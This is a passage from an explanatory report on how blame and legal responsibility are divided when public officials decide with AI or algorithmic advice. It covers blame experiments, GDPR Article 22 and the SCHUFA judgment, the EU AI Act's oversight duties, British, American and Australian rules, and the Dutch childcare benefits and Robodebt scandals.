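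| Mistake | Person judged | Paired with AI | Paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (first experiment) | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified client finances | An employee | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that clients could not afford | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | An employee | 64 | 55 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | Oneself | 56 | 45 |

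In every comparison, the person got a larger share of the responsibility when the partner was an AI. In the first experiment, with 302 participants, people gave themselves 47.8 points on average when paired with an AI and 40.8 when paired with a colleague. Those paired with an AI still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility. Observers assigned more to the person, giving an employee paired with an AI about two-thirds.

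Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people see AI as less autonomous than a human colleague because it works within limits that others set. The person working with it therefore appears to be the one who could have questioned the result. In the second experiment, participants rated the AI as less autonomous, and this accounted for a little under half of the difference in responsibility. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the difference itself, because the researchers did not vary the AI's autonomy. They also had not registered their plans in advance. If the explanation is right, the effect could shrink as AI agents take on more work without instructions.

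These results contradict the Chinese ones less directly than they seem to, because Nyilasy and colleagues asked how two partners should divide responsibility, while Tao and colleagues asked how much blame the authorities deserved. People could blame a ministry less for an AI-assisted error and still hold the caseworker more responsible than the software. The slider also left out the bank and the AI's developer, so participants could assign less responsibility to the AI only by assigning more to the employee.

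The loan experiments also do not test the first prediction, because nobody in them decided alone. They are most relevant to an office that replaces a second official with software. When two officials check each application, each can expect to share the blame for a mistake. After software replaces one of them, the other may get more of the blame for the same mistake in the same job.

Experiments outside public administration have also produced conflicting results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes two about self-driving cars. In one, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made a mistake, while in the other they blamed automated drivers more. People can also give different answers about who is to blame and who should pay. In a study the paper cites, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected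 developers to pay more.

### Assigned and deserved

All these experiments measure the responsibility people assign, which may differ from the responsibility someone deserves. Faas and colleagues note that moral responsibility usually requires that the person's actions contributed to the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. An official who followed a wrong recommendation without the time or information to check it may not meet the second condition. If the public blames that official anyway, the official is in a moral crumple zone.

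The judge in the drunk-driving case met both conditions fairly well, because the judge was free to follow or reject the advice and granting probation allowed the driver back on the road. Respondents were therefore reasonable not to excuse the judge just because the algorithm's advice supported the decision. The result suggests that officials cannot rely on an algorithm to protect them from blame, but it does not show that the public blames people unfairly.

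The loan experiments are harder to judge. Nothing in them suggested that the employee had done wrong, so participants had no evidence for assigning them more responsibility. Yet most philosophers think that an AI system cannot be morally responsible. On that view, participants were right to take responsibility away from the AI, and the slider was badly designed because that responsibility then went to the employee, when it might belong to the bank or the developer.

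Sympathy for victims can also affect blame. Chinese respondents assigned more blame when they had information about how deserving the victims were. That information may affect how bad the error seems, but it does not change how much the official or the AI contributed to it.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* summarises a theory by the psychologist Malle and his colleagues that blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was capable of doing so. People who knew that a caseworker had five minutes per case and needed permission to override the system might therefore blame that caseworker less. None of these experiments on officials or public bodies varied the official's time or power to disagree. They show how people blame someone who appears to have decision authority, but not whether people notice when that authority is missing.

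In their drone experiment, Faas and colleagues varied people's choices but asked the participants to judge themselves. Those left with one action felt less responsible, but they did not hold the AI's developer more responsible than the other participants did. Part of the responsibility seemed to disappear instead of moving to someone else, which is a small, psychological version of the responsibility gap.

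### When officials expect blame

Officials act on the blame they expect, which may differ from what they would get. Fear of blame is one explanation for why Kentucky judges followed an algorithm's bail recommendations. Ozer and colleagues also mention a school therapist, interviewed by *The New Yorker*, who would probably not contradict an AI that rated a student as potentially suicidal, because of possible liability. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher who worked on the mock trials, said of radiologists, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients then undergo unnecessary tests. The equivalent in child protection would be an investigation of a family that the social worker thinks is unnecessary.

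Results from mock jurors give some support to Baird's warning, but the judge experiments suggest that public officials may overestimate the danger of departing from the AI. Such a mistake can last a long time if officials depart from the AI so rarely that few people learn what happens to those who do. Following the AI may also not protect officials from blame, since some members of the public see it as a failure to do the job.

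Officials can have good reason to fear departing from an AI's advice even if the public blames every mistake equally. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that the risk of liability depends on how likely harm is as well as on how people react to it. Suppose an official and an AI disagree about 100 cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them. An official who always follows the AI makes 30 mistakes, while one who always departs from it makes 70 and so receives more than twice as much blame. If the official is right in 70 cases instead, following the AI is riskier, but caseworkers rarely know which situation they are in.

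Some mistakes are also much easier to see than others. A released defendant who kills someone will be in the news, but nobody can identify a prisoner who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Fear of blame therefore pushes officials towards the decision less likely to produce a visible disaster, whether or not the AI recommends it. A judge who fears publicity may follow an algorithm that recommends prison and reject one that recommends release.

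Many officials worry less about the public than about their own managers. The Polish job-centre counsellors who rarely changed a profile feared trouble with supervisors, and they could not have learned from a survey of citizens whether that fear was justified. A manager could do more than such a survey to reduce the fear by not punishing an override that was sensible at the time.

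## What laws, courts and inquiries say about who decided

The public tends to blame whoever appears to have made a decision. In European law, it also matters whether a person made the decision at all, because people have extra rights when a machine alone decides about them. The main rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has such effects. If an official makes the decision with a system's advice, Article 22 does not seem to apply. A public body that says its AI only supports decisions therefore implies that people do not have these extra rights.

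Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions in three situations: a contract requires them, the person has explicitly consented, or legislation authorises them and protects the people affected. Public bodies mostly have to rely on legislation. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the case leaves the authority no room for judgement.

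### When the score is already the decision

A German woman, known in court papers as OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what the information was based on. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions, which is a commercial version of the claim that a system only supports decisions.

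In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision, even though a bank acted afterwards, because the score played a determining role. Article 22 of the GDPR sets three conditions. There must be a decision, which the court read broadly enough to include calculating a score. The decision must be solely automated, as the scoring was. It must also have a legal or similarly significant effect, and on this point the court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

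The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not, because it generally lacks the information. The American bank employees who apologised for refusals they did not understand were in much the same position.

The ruling depends on how heavily banks relied on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the score counts as a decision because of the factual finding that banks relied on it heavily. If lenders often approved people with low scores, the same calculation might only be advice.

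### A caseworker who nearly always agrees

Suppose a benefits agency's model scores 1,000 claims and marks 100 of them as doubtful. One caseworker approves the other 900 and refuses 60 of the doubtful ones. A second caseworker approves 862 of the 900 and refuses 98 of the doubtful ones. Both follow the model in 96% of cases, but the second refuses 98% of the doubtful claims and the first only 60%, so the SCHUFA reasoning fits the second much better. The legally relevant figure is the refusal rate after an adverse score, which an overall agreement rate can hide.

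By this standard, the red rating in the Croydon visa office was probably not a decision in itself, since officials approved 49% of red applications. The Polish profiles were much closer to being decisions, because counsellors rarely changed them and a person's profile determined which help they could apply for.

The judgment does not settle how Article 22 applies to a caseworker. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, but a benefits agency may both run the model and make the decision. If it does, it cannot claim that somebody else holds the explanation. But the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on how many organisations take part. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling as covering a final decision that rests decisively on an automated one, even if the responsible person has formal and substantive power to decide otherwise.

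That reading creates a problem when the system is accurate, because officials who rely heavily on its score produce the same figures as officials who reach the same conclusion through careful, independent judgment. A sensible court would look for evidence that distinguishes the two, such as reasons on file that do not come from the model.

If a court treated the score as the decision, the agency would need legislation that authorises automated decisions, and the claimant could ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. These duties fall on the organisation, which the GDPR calls the controller, not on the caseworker. In this respect, data protection law avoids the accountability-authority asymmetry because it regulates the body that chose the system.

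In disputes with companies, courts have also examined whether the people who approved a decision had a real part in making it. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to block drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic, and treated those decisions as automated. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

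### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Unlike Article 22, it regulates AI that only advises, if the system counts as high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that assess whether people are eligible for public benefits. The Act divides oversight between the supplier (the "provider"), the public body (the "deployer") and the person who oversees the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the supplier's duties, and its *Article 26* sets out the public body's. Both are pages of an online guide to the Act.

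| Who | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it |
| Public body | Must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk; keep its logs for at least six months; use only registered systems; tell people when AI makes or assists decisions about them |
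| Overseer | Has no separate duties under these two articles, but must be able to disregard or reverse the output |

These rules cover much of what a person needs to have a real final say, including knowledge of the system's limits and permission to override it. They do not mention caseloads or protection for staff whose managers dislike overrides. "Necessary support" could include both, but Article 26 also leaves public bodies free to organise their own resources.

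Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act makes the supplier responsible for raising awareness of automation bias, although the public body controls workload and working conditions. They argue that public bodies should have to raise awareness too. They also warn that suppliers may meet the duty with a simple notice, or design systems that encourage officials to reject too much good advice. The public body and the people affected would then suffer the consequences of those errors.

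Even a capable overseer may disagree with the supplier about what counts as an error. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, a supplier treats hiring as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. An AI selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the selection is unfair by the supplier's measure. The overseer may look at the candidates and judge the selection fair. The overseer has to apply discrimination law, and the supplier's threshold does not determine what that law requires.

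The Act has an exception for some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they are not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Suppliers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, and no regulator checks beforehand. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so most risk scores should remain covered, but a tool that prepares case files might be exempt.

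None of the duties in the table applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list that includes benefits. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. An agency that installs a system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore have until August 2030 to give its caseworkers the support that Article 26 describes.

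The same regulation weakened an existing duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The EU prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, whereas Britain now generally allows them with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, which many disability benefit decisions would use.

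The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but it requires anyone assessing it to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which cases count as meaningful involvement. A government could use this power to rule that rushed confirmations do or do not count.

Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gives more detail. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the person should review the decision while it can still change, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have discretion and authority to alter the outcome. This must happen in every case, not just in occasional spot checks. Designing the system or merely typing in data does not count as involvement in its decisions. On that view, the Polish counsellors' power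 to change a profile would count for more than the answers they entered, although their choice of answers often determined the result.

The ICO has found human involvement in hiring that was mainly nominal. Employers told the regulator that hiring managers reviewed applicants' scores and chose candidates themselves. But managers with many applications often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates, and sometimes did not intervene in those cases at all. A single procedure can therefore involve a real human decision for high-scoring applicants and an automated one for the rest.

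Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. Until then, public bodies will remain uncertain what the test means. It is also unclear whether picking a claim for a Universal Credit review is significant enough to count, regardless of who later decides the claim.

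Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, identifies a gap in the new safeguards. They do not apply when human involvement is meaningful, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. A claimant may then have no specific right to learn what the AI recommended.

Ordinary public law can help through the *Tameside* duty, which Huq draws on. It requires public decision-makers to take reasonable steps to find the information they need, and is named after a 1976 case about a minister and a local council. An official who sees that a recommendation conflicts with a medical letter and signs without looking further might breach this duty. But judges usually leave officials considerable freedom to decide how much to investigate, and a claimant who does not know about the recommendation will struggle to show that the official relied on it.

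From 10 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More*, Australian organisations must say in their privacy policies when a computer program makes a significant decision using personal information, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. An agency could not avoid this disclosure by having an official sign the decision. However, a general privacy policy would not tell a claimant how the program affected their case.

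### The Loomis ruling and American state rules

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a risk score in Eric Loomis's sentencing but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Reports containing the score must carry warnings, including that the developer keeps its method secret and that the score describes groups and not the individual.

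These limits require a person to make the decision, but nobody can easily check whether a person did. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That may be true, but people influenced by advice may not know that it influenced them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of the tool was a significant problem. Loomis could see his score but could not examine how the software had weighed the answers behind it.

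A 2019 Idaho law limits that secrecy for the tools judges use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Defendants may review the data and calculations behind their own scores, and developers cannot use trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. The defence can use this information to challenge a score, although a judge may still follow the score too readily.

Rules from California's privacy regulator, approved in 2025, apply when a private company uses technology to replace or substantially replace a human decision. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. This test resembles the British one, but it does not bind government agencies.

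### Do oversight rules work?

The best-known criticism of such rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American researcher Ben Green. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that research suggests they often cannot do, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that involving a person can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift blame from the agency and its supplier to frontline staff.

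Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion warning that keeping a person involved is not always a feasible corrective and that, in experiments, this arrangement could give AI more autonomy than its supporting role was meant to allow. The AI Act still relies on human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily establish whether that oversight is effective.

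Green proposes that agencies justify a system before they use it. They would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. The burden of proof would fall on the agency rather than on the caseworker who is expected to catch errors.

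Defenders of oversight reply that it often fails because institutions support it badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) says an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, adequate knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2024) proposes assuming that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives, and building in safeguards such as collective decisions, limited terms and outside review.

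Whether human oversight works seems to depend on the system and the office. Screeners in Allegheny County often noticed wrong scores, but when Swedish caseworkers departed from their algorithm, they made results slightly worse on average. A law that requires only a human decision would treat both offices alike. Green's demand for evidence in advance that oversight works is therefore persuasive even to someone who thinks it can work.

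### Agreement rates as a warning

To gather such evidence, organisations can monitor how often officials accept or reject a system's advice, as the ICO's older guidance on AI recommends. The guidance warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as solely automated.

This is a sensible use of agreement rates, because a high rate is a reason to look at the files but doesn't prove carelessness. An auditor could separate favourable scores from adverse ones, since the hiring managers responded differently to each. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. They doubt that a single decision could ever prove automation bias, because showing a bias usually takes many decisions.

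A legal target for overrides would be a mistake. Officials who had to reject 5% of recommendations could meet the target by rejecting good ones at random, which would harm claimants and make the figures look better.

Monitoring also depends on records that not every office keeps. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but some appeals could finish after that, and a system's automatic log may not include the official's reasons. Without a record of how the caseworker was involved, nobody can show whether they made the decision. In its draft guidance, the ICO asks organisations to keep such a record.

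### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Official inquiries can examine decisions made before a case began, which individual appeals rarely do. AI played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but it does not explain most of the harm. Parents received childcare allowances in advance, and if they could not prove that they had paid their own share of the costs, the benefits office could reclaim the whole year's allowance. A small shortfall could leave parents owing tens of thousands of euros.

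The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated how the office chose whom to check. It reported in 2020 that a risk model trained on past cases selected applications for officials to examine, and that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Other families came under suspicion when fraud teams investigated everyone who used a particular childcare agency, a method that did not require AI. The office demanded full repayment because of how officials and judges interpreted the law.

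In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed parliament for passing legislation that left too little room for individual circumstances, ministers for pressing for action on fraud, the benefits office for treating whole groups as suspects, and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh reading of the law for years. In October 2019, the highest administrative court reversed its position and accepted that the office could reclaim less than the full amount. Until then, officials had decided each case without using this discretion, which the courts later said the law gave them.

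The government resigned in January 2021, and the data protection regulator later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), concluded that government, parliament and the courts had all failed, and that a similar injustice could happen again.

### Robodebt

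From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which did not use AI, compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with annual income figures from the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation shows A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, when the person earned nothing. A claimant who had reported everything correctly could receive a debt notice, and had to find old payslips to disprove it.

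The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced the idea to officials in the Department of Human Services. Lawyers in another department had advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention the problem. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make an obvious inquiry. Morrison rejected the finding.

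Software then applied the rule with little human checking. Some frontline staff saw the mistakes, and a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned senior managers that the department was wrongly taking people's money. From 2017, tribunal members also overturned individual claimants' debts. The department did not appeal, so those decisions stayed unpublished and the scheme continued under the same rule until the government conceded a test case in late 2019.

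The scheme raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people. The government repaid or cancelled the debts and paid compensation. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
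| Who designed the decisions | Legislators wrote the repayment law; the benefits office built the risk model | Officials in the Department of Human Services |
| Who approved them | Ministers and parliament | Cabinet |
| Who applied them | Benefits officials, with the courts' support until 2019 | Mostly software, with staff handling queries |
| Who answered for them | The government resigned; the tax administration paid a fine | The state repaid people; 12 officials breached the code of conduct |
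| What was AI | The model that selected claims for checks | Nothing |

Under the ICO's draft guidance, when software simply applies a rule that people have set, those people made the decision. Robodebt's design fits this principle, which would attribute the averaging to the officials who chose it and the ministers who approved it. But safeguards for automated decisions might then not cover some of the simplest and most damaging automation.

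The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain on their websites, in plain language, when and how they automate decisions. Agencies have been slow to do so. Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* describes an official review, in October 2025, of 23 agencies authorised by legislation to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed that they automated decisions in the information they must publish about their operations, and 43% did not mention automation there at all. None had published a policy on automated decisions.

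### The United Arab Emirates plans for AI that decides

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The Dubai Media Office's official statement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as saying the agents are for "autonomous execution and decision-making". He also said that AI models could now carry out a series of actions without human intervention. Few governments have so openly described AI as making decisions rather than supporting them.

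The departure is not complete, because the prime minister also called AI a partner that would "support decisions" in the same statement. In August, more than 100 federal officials met under the principle "human leads, AI enables" to start the delivery phase, according to Noqta, a technology site. These descriptions can be reconciled if people set the aims and agents handle the cases, but officials would still have much less authority over individual decisions than the usual promise implies.

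The Dubai Media Office reports that the first four agents cover procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Their authority could differ greatly. A technical support agent may only reset a password, whereas a tax agent might choose whom to audit or calculate what a business owes. According to the same office, the Cabinet has also approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees.

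One advantage of saying openly that AI decides, rather than that it supports decisions, is that no caseworker has to sign for a result the system produced, but somebody still has to answer for that result. The April statement makes ministers and directors general answerable for how quickly they adopt AI agents and how well they master the tools. It does not say who must answer when an agent decides a case wrongly, or how the person affected can challenge the result.
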